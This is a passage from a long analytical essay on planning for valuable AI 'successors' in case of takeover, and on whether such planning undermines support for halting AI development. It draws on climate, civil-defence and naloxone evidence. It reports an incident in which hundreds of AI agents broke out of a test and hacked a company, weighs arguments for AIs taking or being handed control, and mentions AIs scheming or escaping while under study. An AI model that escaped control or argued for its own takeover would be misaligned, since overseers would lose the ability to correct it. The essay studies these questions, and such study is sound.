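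Another approach is to prepare a plan but use it only after a stated trigger. Jurkovic does this with federal lobbying, which would become a priority only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. In that attack, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked a company that hosts AI models. A successor plan might apply only after talks on a halt had collapsed and a company was about to build a system it couldn't show it could control. This would show that the planners hadn't given up, but the trigger has to come early enough for the plan to be useful. Developers must shape an AI's character before it takes over, and research on how to do that takes time, so only the use of the methods can wait for the trigger.

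Triggers are also easy to change. *Do not accept* records that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development it couldn't make safe, then dropped the promise in 2026 because a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing. A company that wants to continue has a reason to ignore a trigger for stopping, and people who favor a fallback would be tempted to announce too soon that its trigger had been met. An outside body could decide whether a trigger has been met, but AI companies would have to give it access to their systems and accept its judgment.

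Planners can also say plainly that they prefer a halt, which removes much of the ambiguity behind the defeatism objection. Skeptics may not believe them, because saying so takes almost no effort. Planners could be more convincing if they gave time or money to the campaign for a halt, but that might annoy AI companies, whose help they need because only those companies can train the most powerful models. A researcher who privately considers a halt hopeless would have to either say so, which could spread pessimism, or pretend otherwise.

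Low publicity would limit the harm from people who read only the title. It would give successionists less to quote and keep the subject away from the halt campaign. But it would also make recruitment harder and remove any chance of alarming governments into acting. Fewer critics would see the work, so mistakes about which traits to encourage, or how well the training works, would take longer to find.

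Actual secrecy would be much worse. If a newspaper discovered that AI safety researchers had been privately deciding what sort of AI should rule after us, few people would believe that those researchers had wanted a halt all along. The public would also have had no say in the choice. In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky opposed deceiving people about how little hope there was, partly because they would have no reason to trust the deceivers when a real chance appeared and everyone had to act together. Planners can keep the work quiet without hiding it by publishing in specialist journals under dull titles and answering questions honestly.

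## Whether valuable successors would make a halt less worth having

If AI successors could be valuable, people who worry less about takeover and lose interest in a halt may be drawing the correct conclusion, just as a homeowner with a fireproof safe may be right not to pay for new wiring. Calling their loss of interest "moral hazard" implies that they have made a mistake. Barnett (2026) argues against delay in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, starting from a premise that successor planners share.

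### From a shared premise to a case against delay

The longtermist argument, which appeals to the very distant future, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom estimated that a civilization spread across space could support more than 10²³ lives. The few billion lives that faster technology might save are negligible by comparison, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk matters more than speed. By this arithmetic, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years. Many supporters of a halt apply the same reasoning to AI.

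Barnett thinks it doesn't transfer, for the following reasons:

1. An asteroid that sterilized Earth would destroy the whole of that future, because nobody would be left to settle space.
2. An AI takeover would leave the AIs, who could build a civilization and settle space themselves. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement".
3. That civilization could matter morally. Barnett's basic premises in *A reflection on the posts I have written in the last few months* include that future AIs are quite likely to be moral patients, and that we shouldn't discriminate against them on arbitrary grounds.
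4. Takeover therefore threatens the eight billion people alive today, but not the 10²³ lives.
5. An AI able to kill eight billion people could also cure their diseases, so delay costs lives too, and we have to weigh one set of deaths against the other.

Successor planners accept some version of step 3. Barnett has argued elsewhere that people who accept it and still treat AI takeover like an asteroid strike can't be relying on utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it. Barnett concludes that they must be attached to the human species as such.

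Step 4 needs more support, though. Suppose an AI civilization would be worth 90 percent as much as a human one, which would satisfy Christiano's definition of a good successor. Takeover would still lose value equal to a tenth of 10²³ lives, which is more than a trillion times the number of people now alive. Barnett can avoid the result of Bostrom's arithmetic only if AI civilizations would be just as valuable as human ones on average, or if our efforts would make no lasting difference.

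He argues that an AI civilization could turn out far better or far worse than a human one, and with so little evidence he would rather suspend judgment than assume it would be worse. He also says that supporters of delay have to show that it would have a permanent and predictable effect on the far future, because it may only postpone an AI-controlled world that will arrive anyway. He doubts that anyone can predict such an effect over the next billion years, since experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty.

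Successor planners can't accept either claim. If nobody can tell which AIs would make better successors, they have nothing to aim for, and if present efforts have no lasting effect, neither does work on an AI's character. Anyone who thinks successor planning is worthwhile has therefore already rejected much of what Barnett's conclusion depends on.

### How much an unaligned AI would be worth

Barnett has reasons to expect unaligned AIs to create something of value. Consciousness has probably evolved more than once, since octopuses and humans both seem to have it and their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. AIs also learn from human writing, so even a misaligned one would probably pick up many of our ideas about what matters. An AI with a goal that looks pointless might still enjoy achieving it, much as people enjoy owning luxury watches. And humans aren't devoted to maximizing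 well-being either, since they eat meat and spend most of their money on themselves and their families.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, they doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious in the way that matters morally. Several forum readers objected to Barnett that, even if it was, people who set out to create good lives could get far more well-being from the same computers than AIs would produce as a by-product of pursuing other goals. So the important question is how many of those in charge would want to create good lives.

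In one reader's toy model, there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. If humans keep control and each of their sets gets an equal share, yours gets a thousandth of the future. If the AIs' values are a random sample from the million, your expected share is only a millionth. Barnett answered that the next generation of humans will have new values too, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. The reader replied that future humans will share much more of our background than AIs will. Assuming a random sample is still too pessimistic for AIs trained on human writing, but their values would have to be much closer to ours than random ones to make up the thousandfold difference.

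Selection also matters, because the AIs we have to evaluate are the ones that seized power against their makers' wishes, so their training has already failed in at least one important respect. One supporter of preventing takeover made this point but still guessed that such AIs might achieve 10 to 30 percent of the value of human control.

In the same exchange, an opponent of long delays roughly valued aligned AI at 100 if built tomorrow and 50 if built in a century, because the people and communities that exist today will be gone by then. The figures for unaligned AI were 15 and 25. If alignment has a 20 percent chance of working now, building AI tomorrow is worth 32 on average, and waiting a century is better if it raises that chance above 28 percent. If the chance of alignment working now is above about 41 percent, no improvement could justify waiting that long. So even on this opponent's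 figures, a very long halt is better if alignment is going badly.

### The people alive now

Barnett grants that takeover could be "an absolute disaster" for everyone alive when it happens. He would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one.

Most people's views fall somewhere between those two offers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the world's population. If AI could save all of them and only present lives count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. One of Barnett's critics expects a delay to lower the risk by more than that. Barnett expects a much smaller reduction, because planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer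 through widespread use. But engineers could learn from plane crashes because most people weren't on the plane, whereas nobody would be able to redesign an AI after a takeover.

Bostrom's new paper considers only people who already exist, and its conclusions favor speed much more than those of his 2003 essay. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, so *x* can be as high as 97 percent.

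That compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom's equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the threshold is about 19 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent justifies waiting just over nine years, and one that starts at 20 percent justifies about eight months.

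However, in this simple version one person in 40 dies each year, while 170,000 deaths a day is closer to one in 130. Real death rates are also low for the young and rise with age. With the actual rate, the threshold is about 6 percent, and a starting risk of 20 percent would justify waiting roughly a decade. Bostrom's other models add many refinements, but an argument against a halt based on his short delays depends heavily on the assumed death rate.

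These calculations don't include the value of a successor, but an AI's willingness to spare people would change the results. Suppose an AI takeover is 50 percent likely and would kill everyone. If work on goodwill meant that only 40 percent of takeovers were deadly, the risk of death would fall to 20 percent. If the survivors also got their 1,400 years, the best delay by Bostrom's formula would shrink from nine years to eight months. Bostrom observes that even a 100 percent chance of misalignment could be tolerable if most people would survive it.

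Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but patients choose their own surgery. A forum critic pointed out that his model gives the same answer for a procedure certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and extend the lives of the other 3 percent, which almost everyone would find appalling. Another reader asked who gave AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives. Barnett replied that he judges actions by their results, and that he isn't persuaded causing a death is worse than allowing one. For readers who do think it is worse, valuable successors don't help justify the risk, because a benefit to others doesn't excuse endangering people without their consent.

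### Preferring our own kind

At a birthday party in 2015, the Google cofounder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk answered that he was indeed "pro-human", as Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts.

A longer defense of Musk's answer appeared on a forum for AI safety researchers. Its author would not agree to replace family members with smarter, kinder and happier strangers, and feels much the same about the species. The author could accept very gradual change, provided each generation came from the previous one and had its approval. This view doesn't require believing that human biology has special moral worth, just as parents can love their own children most without claiming that everyone else should love those children most.

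Barnett is also partial to his family and friends and to people now living. But he finds loyalty to humanity as a category strange, and compares it to a nationalist's willingness to sacrifice citizens for the nation. He asks us to imagine a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone now alive gets a hundred years of utopia and a painless death, after which conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone now alive gets two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He thinks most people would choose the first.

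They probably would, but this only shows that people wouldn't accept torture for the sake of the species. They might still accept waiting longer for cures for some diseases. Many people also want their grandchildren to have grandchildren, which is an attachment to particular families as much as to a category.

### Keeping the choice open

One forum reader argued that even if Barnett is right that AI civilizations might be wonderful, a utilitarian should still want humans to stay in control for now. If we later discover that it would be good for AIs to fill the universe, we can still let them, but we can't undo a takeover. Christiano made a similar argument for preferring aligned AI to a good successor. Yudkowsky and Soares, the halt's best-known advocates, endorse one day building minds that surpass humanity, but object to killing everyone who is in the way.

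Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose a future with humans in control and no successors is worth 1, and an AI civilization would be worth either 1.6 or 0.6, with equal probability, but we don't yet know which. Handing the world to AIs today is worth 1.1 on average, which is better than keeping it forever. But if we wait until we know, and hand it over only if the AI civilization would be worth 1.6, the average is 1.3. So even someone who expects AIs to be better than us, on balance, should prefer to wait.

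This depends on people learning something and being willing to act on it. With no chance of that, waiting would be worth only 1, and in this example the chance has to be above one in three for waiting to be the better choice. Barnett objects to the option-value argument mainly because it relies on the human species to make the eventual choice, which he finds arbitrary. He says we will all be replaced anyway, either by AIs or by later humans with values of their own. Someone who shares his low opinion of human altruism might put the chance below one in three. But people who expect AIs to be worth less than human control on average don't need to trust anybody's wisdom, because by their estimate waiting is better even if humanity learns nothing.

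Successor planners could make a halt more useful by doing the thinking it allows time for. An early halt might not help much with the practical side of this work. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first full system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he would rather move quickly to that point and then pause. That advice is risky if companies can't be trusted to stop there, or if the system escapes while researchers are studying it.

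### A halt that never ends

If we care about all future lives equally, a year's delay matters little, because by one estimate it loses only about one ten-billionth of the resources that civilization could eventually reach. The main danger is that the halt never ends. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyze timing from this impartial perspective too, but left that for future work that might never get done.

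Bostrom's paper explains how a halt could become permanent. A swimmer at the edge of a cold lake can decide to go in but keep putting it off for another moment. Governments could put off superintelligence in the same way, especially if the people in charge were always healthy enough to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a tightly enforced international halt would leave competitors nowhere to work. He also worries that enforcement could become totalitarian. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, which does nothing to ease that concern.

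A simple formula shows how much risk of permanence is acceptable. Let human control, with the choice of successors still open, be worth 1. Without a halt, there is a probability *t* of takeover, which is worth *a* on average. With a halt, there is a probability *n* that it never ends, and a permanent halt is worth *z*. If a halt that does end always leads to safe AI, the halt is better when

*t*(1 − *a*) > *n*(1 − *z*).

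The table gives the highest acceptable *n* when *t* is 30 percent. Someone who mainly wants civilization to fill the universe might set *z* at 0.1, since a permanent halt could keep us on one planet. Someone who would be fairly content with human life continuing on Earth might set *z* at 0.6.

| Average value of a takeover (*a*) | Highest acceptable *n* if *z* = 0.1 | Highest acceptable *n* if *z* = 0.6 |
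|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 8% |

The assumption that AI is safe after a halt is optimistic. If takeover were still 15 percent likely after the halt, the limits in the *z* = 0.1 column would be a little over half as high. Treaties that expire unless renewed would reduce *n*, but a government that expects the halt to expire has more reason to prepare for the next race.

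### Where the two plans compete

For someone who values all beings impartially, successor planning and a halt compete, because planning raises *a*, the average value of a takeover, and so lowers how much risk of a permanent halt is worth accepting. At present the effect is tiny. In the main moral hazard example, planning raised *a* from 0.05 to 0.06, which would lower the limit in the table's top left entry from 31.7 to 31.3 percent. The competition would be serious only if *a* was high. That could be because planners had succeeded, in which case it would be reasonable to lose interest in a halt, or because most AIs would have turned out well anyway, in which case planning would have had little to improve. Impartial people who expect an ordinary takeover to be nearly worthless have the strongest reasons to want both a halt and successor planning as a fallback.

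For people who care only about the present generation, planning for valuable successors would make a long halt less worth having only if it produced a reliable way to make AIs spare us. They might also oppose a long halt for reasons unrelated to successors, particularly if they are old or ill.

People who think that AIs have no right to take the world without our consent, or who want humanity to continue for its own sake, can most easily combine planning for valuable successors with trying to prevent a takeover. They have just as much reason to prevent one however good the successor would be. They can still support planning in case prevention fails, although someone who cares only about humans would want that planning to focus on goodwill and avoiding spite.

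Many people are drawn to more than one of these views. A forum commenter suggested a compromise: people with ordinary human attachments would get everything within a billion light-years, and impartial utilitarians would get the rest of the reachable universe. Another reader objected that the first group wouldn't want to risk everything they love for the second group's small chance of utopia. A halt would remove much of that objection, since the utilitarians could wait for safer AI and lose almost nothing, whereas neither group would have anything to bargain with after a takeover.

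## Evidence from climate policy, civil defence and public health

The worry that a fallback weakens prevention is much older than successor planning. Opponents of fallout shelters raised it during the Cold War, climate campaigners have argued about it for decades, and economists who study drug overdoses have debated it more recently. Some of these disputes led to experiments that tested whether people relax when they hear about a fallback.

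### Experiments on solar geoengineering

The best-studied fallback is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. In the best-known version, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, imitating a large volcanic eruption. This could lower temperatures quickly and fairly cheaply, but carbon dioxide would keep accumulating and making the oceans more acidic. Critics fear that people who hear about the idea will see less need to cut emissions.

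*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2015) reports the first experiment on whether knowing about spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet changes what people do. The researchers gave 658 members of a German online panel €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which cost €1 each and canceled 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. One group had just read about climate change. Another had also read about the spraying, including its risks. A third had read extra material about climate change, to control for the length of the text. The people who had read about the spraying bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 in the first group and 4.22 in the third.

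Purchases didn't fall, but it is less clear that they rose. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Merk and colleagues found a significant increase, of about 0.77 offsets, only after adjusting for education, attitudes and other characteristics. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, point out that some of those adjustments used answers people gave after reading the text, which may have influenced the answers. Merk and colleagues also left out nearly half of the people who finished the experiment, mostly for going too fast to have read the material.

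In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024), Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ran a larger test with 2,284 Americans and hid its purpose by asking about several topics. Participants earned up to 30 pence in a quiz and could donate it to one of three charities, one of which worked on climate change. The climate charity received donations from 15.4 percent of those who had read about solar geoengineering, 14.3 percent of those who had read about ordinary climate policy and 14.8 percent of those who had read about racism. The rates of clicking on a climate petition were just as close. Average support for a carbon tax was slightly lower in the geoengineering group, at 3.71 on a five-point scale compared with about 3.80 in the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

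This is good evidence against a large effect. But the usual margin of error around the donation result still includes a fall of almost three percentage points, which is nearly a fifth of all donations. By the break-even condition, successor planning would not be worthwhile if it reduced a 10 percent chance of a halt by about a tenth. The experiment was careful and included more than 2,000 people, but it can't rule out an effect of that size.

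Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* reports three experiments with Facebook ads for a large American environmental group, with about 340,000 observations in total. In the first, 171,607 people saw an ad and 1.88 percent of them "liked" the group's page. Ads that presented solar geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy did about as well as ads that presented clean technology the same way. However, a "like" takes almost no effort and is hard to interpret, because someone who responds to an ad about geoengineering might be supporting the technology or just the environmental group.

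Other studies measured only attitudes. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021), Americans who had learned about geoengineering were significantly more likely to support a proposed national carbon tax. Antoan and colleagues surveyed 2,509 Americans about eight climate policies. Information about geoengineering had no significant effect on average support, whether or not people also read a message about cutting emissions. The largest estimated change was an increase of about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

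The main contrary result comes from Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, who gave Americans different descriptions of geoengineering and measured their support for emissions cuts. According to SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, an overview from an information site on solar geoengineering, support fell only when the description called geoengineering a "great solution" that left little more to do. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo read the same study as finding a reduction under every description, though not always a significant one. On either reading, support for emissions cuts is more likely to fall after a promotional description than after a balanced one.

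The most recent overview, SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, reaches much the same conclusion. Most studies of public attitudes find no loss of support for emissions cuts, and some find that support rises. This suggests that a paper describing a valuable AI successor as a poor and uncertain consolation is unlikely to do much harm to public support for a halt, though a company that advertised its AI as a worthy heir to humanity might do more.

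### The alarm effect

Learning about a fallback can also make people more worried. They may infer that the climate is in very bad shape if serious scientists are considering dimming the sun. This alarm would explain why people who hear of a drastic fallback sometimes put more effort into prevention. Successor planning might frighten governments into halting AI development in the same way.

Merk and colleagues tested whether greater alarm about climate change explained the apparent increase in offset purchases by asking people who had read about spraying particles how it had affected them. Forty-two percent said they were now more alarmed and only 3 percent said less. But the people whose alarm hadn't changed also bought more offsets, on average about 0.8 more than people who hadn't read about the technology. Greater alarm therefore can't explain most of the increase, if there was one.

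Merk and colleagues suggest that people feared the remedy and bought offsets so that nobody would ever have to use it. Purchases did rise among people who opposed even laboratory research on the technology, but they also rose among those who had no objection to the research, so this doesn't fully explain the increase either.

Antoan and colleagues found a similar fear. People who read about geoengineering were more likely to agree, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, that without emissions cuts we might end up using unproven technologies with harmful consequences. They were also less likely to think technology could solve the problem without such cuts. Yet their support for climate policies hardly changed. The alarm effect seems to change people's beliefs, but there is much weaker evidence that it leads them to act.

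People could also come to fear successor planning itself, if they were horrified that researchers were choosing humanity's replacement. That fear might increase support for a halt, but it could turn the public against AI safety researchers, whose advice a government would need to design one.

Whether a fallback alarms people or lets them relax may depend on how good it is. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, had groups play a game in which cutting emissions required cooperation and solar geoengineering was also available. Its availability generally made players cooperate more on emissions. But as geoengineering became more effective and its effects more certain, they cut emissions less. Players who stood to gain most from geoengineering tended to do less to cut emissions, while those it could hurt did more, to make it less important.

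If successor planning follows that pattern, it should be fairly harmless today, when nobody knows whether it works. It would threaten prevention more as it improved, although by then some relaxation of prevention efforts would be justified.

### What companies and governments might do

Gernot Wagner, who ran the Facebook experiments with Merk, told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?*, 2024) that public opinion often matters "a lot less than what vested interests want". An oil company can use geoengineering as an argument against a carbon tax even if the company itself isn't reassured by it.

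The evidence about governments consists mostly of people's predictions. Cherry et al. (2024), in *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification*, surveyed delegates to two United Nations climate conferences. About 46 percent expected that adding solar geoengineering to the negotiations would make it harder to meet the emissions targets in the Paris Agreement. These delegates know the negotiations well, but only 871 people took part, or 4.4 percent of those the invitation could have reached. In a *New Scientist* survey described by SRM360, 68 percent of 120 climate researchers counted weaker support for emissions cuts among the most serious risks of solar geoengineering. SRM360 also asked 29 specialists how much geoengineering would delay progress on emissions, and their answers ranged from a substantial delay to a substantial acceleration.

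Experts may be too pessimistic about other people. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe an experiment by Andrews, Delton and Kline in which some participants played citizens facing a climate disaster and others played policymakers. The citizens showed no moral hazard, but the policymakers somewhat expected them to. This kind of mistake could do damage in the two-state game, where a government that wrongly expected its rival to relax might abandon a halt that both still wanted.

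A fallback can also change prices even if public attitudes stay the same. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) presents an economic model in which solar geoengineering at first lowers the carbon tax, which helps fossil fuels. If everyone is certain that the geoengineering will continue, it also discourages research on removing carbon dioxide from the air. In the main version of the model, this lasts until the concentration of carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today. If the geoengineering might suddenly stop, it encourages that research instead. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a fallback does less harm to prevention when everyone knows it could fail.

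AI companies don't pay anything like a carbon tax that would fall as successors improve. If governments ever made companies pay for the danger they create, people could cite good news about successors to argue for charging them less.

### Adaptation to climate change

The closest historical parallel to the defeatism objection is the long resistance to climate adaptation, which means coping with a changing climate through measures such as building sea walls and planting hardier crops. Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute says in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation* that for years nobody talked about adaptation because people thought it "meant giving up on mitigation efforts", or cutting emissions. Al Gore, then the most famous climate campaigner, argued against adaptation in the 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*.

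In February 2007, Roger Pielke Jr., Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz challenged this attitude in the *Nature* article "Lifting the Taboo on Adaptation". They argued that building resilient societies would do more to secure people's future than cutting emissions alone, according to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*. In *LA Times on Adaptation*, Pielke (2008) wrote that it is insidious to assume that support for adaptation must come at the expense of support for mitigation.

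Gore changed his mind soon afterward. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) quotes him telling *The Economist*, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention." Gore now thought that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. Pielke welcomed the change but argued that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as people saw it as a consequence of failing to cut emissions. In Pielke's view, adaptation makes sense in New Delhi and New Orleans whatever happens to emissions.

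Adaptation is now an ordinary part of climate policy, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 includes a goal for it. We can't know whether this weakened efforts to cut emissions, as SRM360's *Facts and Myths* acknowledges, because we can't observe a world where adaptation stayed taboo. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by 14 percent in the nine years before the Paris Agreement and by 3 percent in the nine years after it, so there is no obvious sign that it did. But solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same period, so emissions growth might have slowed even more if governments had talked only about prevention. SRM360 also reports that opponents of strict emissions cuts have promoted adaptation as an alternative, which is what we would expect if the respectability objection is right.

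Two experiments found no evidence that discussing adaptation to climate change reduces people's concern about it or their support for cutting emissions. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people news articles about a new technology and varied the benefit described. In the first experiment, the technology was a form of irrigation that could save water, cut emissions or protect farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates who read the other versions, but the second experiment did not reproduce this result.

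In *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018) asked a similar question in a survey experiment with 2,000 Americans, and told some of them what adaptation would cost. In an article for a general audience in The Conversation, *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs*, they reassure campaigners who worry that raising the subject will weaken support for prevention. Both studies measured stated attitudes, so they are weak evidence of how people vote or spend money.

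Critics who called adapting to climate change a form of surrender were probably wrong about how the public would react, and their taboo on the subject delayed useful work. But a sea wall protects a city from ordinary storms even if the climate stops changing, whereas most work on the character of a future AI ruler is useful only if AI takes over.

### Fallout shelters

During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President John F. Kennedy urged Americans to prepare for nuclear fallout and asked Congress to pay for shelters. The humane case for shelters was that they might save millions of people if war came. Critics answered that shelters would make war more thinkable. A president who believed most of the country would survive might take bigger risks, and the Soviet Union might see the shelters as preparation for an American attack.

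Some supporters of civil defence thought being less afraid was an advantage. The strategist Herman Kahn argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that it would make American threats more believable, because an enemy might not believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. Kahn and the critics therefore agreed that protection could make a government bolder, but not about whether that was desirable.

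The former American arms negotiator Paul Nitze drew the inference about hostile intentions in a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He treated Soviet civil defence as one sign that Moscow hoped to come out ahead in a nuclear war. The Soviets might have described this fallback as purely protective, but it gave a rival another reason to distrust them.

In Britain, civil defence seems to have alarmed people more than it reassured them. The government's 1980 booklet *Protect and Survive* showed families how to make a shelter at home from doors and bags of earth. The historian E. P. Thompson replied with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from a few thousand members to tens of thousands within a few years. In 1982 the government called off a national civil defence exercise after many local councils refused to take part. The booklet was only part of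 the cause, since people were also protesting against American cruise missiles due to arrive in Britain.

This evidence does not settle whether civil defence made nuclear war more likely. The United States never built enough good shelters to protect most of its people, so no president could rely on them. Switzerland built enough for nearly everyone but had no nuclear weapons, so its shelters could not have made it more reckless with them. The strongest lesson for successor planning is that a government that paid for research on which AIs should succeed us might make a rival suspect that it did not intend to honor a halt.

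### Naloxone and drug use

The drug naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose within minutes. In the 2010s, most American states changed their laws to make it easier to get. Because the states did this at different times, economists could compare each state before and after the change. They studied behavior, measured by hospital visits, crimes and deaths, rather than what people said they would do.

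In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee reported evidence of moral hazard from naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. After states expanded access to it, opioid-related emergency visits and thefts rose. Deaths did not fall overall, and in the Midwest they rose by 14 percent. Doleac and Mukherjee concluded that some people used opioids more, or more dangerously, because an overdose had become less likely to kill them.

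These results have other possible explanations. People who would have died at home may go to the hospital once someone has revived them, so emergency visits can rise even if nobody takes more drugs. Fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was spreading through the Midwest at about the same time. A new law also doesn't guarantee that drug users or their friends will have naloxone when they need it.

Daniel Rees, Joseph Sabia and colleagues compared states in a similar way in *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2017) and found that the laws reduced opioid deaths by about 9 to 11 percent. When similar methods give such different answers, the results probably depend a lot on which years and laws the researchers include. In the *BMJ* in 2013, Alexander Walley and colleagues used a more direct measure, the number of people who received naloxone and training in 19 Massachusetts communities. In places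 and years with the most participants, the death rate from opioid overdoses was 46 percent lower than where there was no program. Hospital visits for overdoses didn't change significantly. The communities weren't chosen at random, but these results make a large increase in risky drug use seem unlikely.

Naloxone can also save lives on balance even if it makes some people less careful. If an antidote halves the chance that an overdose is fatal, the number of overdoses would have to double before the antidote stopped reducing deaths. Successor planning is a much weaker remedy, so its margin is much smaller. In the main moral hazard example, a rise of about 1 percent in the number of takeovers would cancel its benefit.

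### Where the comparison breaks down

In most of these cases, the fallback protects the people who might make less effort. Naloxone lets the drug user survive an overdose, the shelter protects the family, and someone who burns more gasoline still gets the cooler summer. A valuable successor may protect no humans at all, so the public has even less reason to relax its efforts than participants in the climate experiments did. Most of those experiments found little sign that people relaxed. Research on persuading an AI to spare us is more like naloxone, so it deserves more scrutiny for moral hazard than research on which AIs would run a good civilization.

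Adaptation is a partial exception. When a rich country pays for sea walls in a poor one, the walls protect other people, but the payment may still make people in the rich country feel less guilty about their emissions. An AI engineer who takes comfort in the idea of a worthy successor is in a similar position. None of the experiments above tested this kind of relief on people who earn their living from the work that creates the danger. For a better test, researchers could give a short account of successor planning to half of a group of several hundred engineers at AI companies, then check whether that half donated less than the others to a campaign for a halt or were less willing to sign a safety petition.

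The people in these experiments also read about the fallback once, for a few minutes, and then made a small decision alone. A campaign for a halt would last for years, and its members would watch one another for signs of doubt. Buying a carbon offset does some good whatever other people do, but a country that halts AI development alone may achieve very little. Collective despair is therefore more dangerous in the AI case than an experiment on individuals could show.

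Timing may be the biggest difference. Klein thought the taboo on adaptation weakened because people could see storms, droughts and floods, and were adapting regardless. The campaigners' mistake lasted twenty years but was recoverable, because the damage arrived gradually and much of the work could still begin late. An AI takeover might come without such warning, and developers would have to influence an AI's character before it happened, so a taboo on successor planning that lasted until a takeover was visible would be lifted too late.

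## Evidence from the dispute over handing control to AI

In late 2026, AI companies, journalists and safety researchers argued in public about whether humanity should one day hand control to a benevolent AI. If the defeatism objection is right, talk of good AI rulers should make people more willing to accept one, and this dispute is the closest thing to a real test of that. The evidence is indirect, because people would choose a handover but not a takeover. Handover to an AI of proven good character is also much easier to like, so if talk of it wins few people over, essays on making a takeover less terrible will probably win over even fewer. If it wins many people over, the essays still might not, since someone who would gladly give power to such an AI might be horrified by one that seized it.

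### The case for handing over control

The fullest argument for handing control to AI was published in June, months before the dispute. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs could become more virtuous and far more intelligent than people, and that very rapid technological change will require decisions faster than humans can make them. The essay is a guest post in Forethought's newsletter and does not represent Forethought's position. It favors AIs that keep revising their values as they reflect, because locking in today's moral beliefs would preserve their mistakes.

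Much of the argument depends on a guess about how badly humans would do. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world optimized for a compromise among reasonable moral theories would be worth less than a tenth of one optimized for the correct values, and that a world like ours, which nobody optimizes for any particular values, would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise world. If the best world is worth 1, continued human control is worth less than 0.01. A handover with a one-in-fifty chance of reaching the best world would then be worth 0.02 even if it otherwise produced nothing, more than twice as much as human control. Guesses this extreme make even a reckless handover look attractive, unless a failed handover could be worse than nothing.

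Before handing control to AIs, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming. The AIs should also be good at philosophy, willing to change their minds, stable in what they want and vastly more intelligent than us. They should have a record of good decisions in less important jobs, such as running a company. Current models fail to meet at least one of these conditions, according to the essay, because their preferences aren't stable.

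Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that handover would disenfranchise humans by arguing that representative democracy is already a kind of handoff, since voters let politicians decide for them. One route to handover would be to give AIs political rights and let them outvote humans. But voters can dismiss a politician at the next election, and it is hard to see how they would dismiss a superintelligence. A reader commenting in Forethought's newsletter raised another problem, which is that companies and governments can rewrite an AI's values, so whoever had that power over the ruling AIs would control every institution at once.

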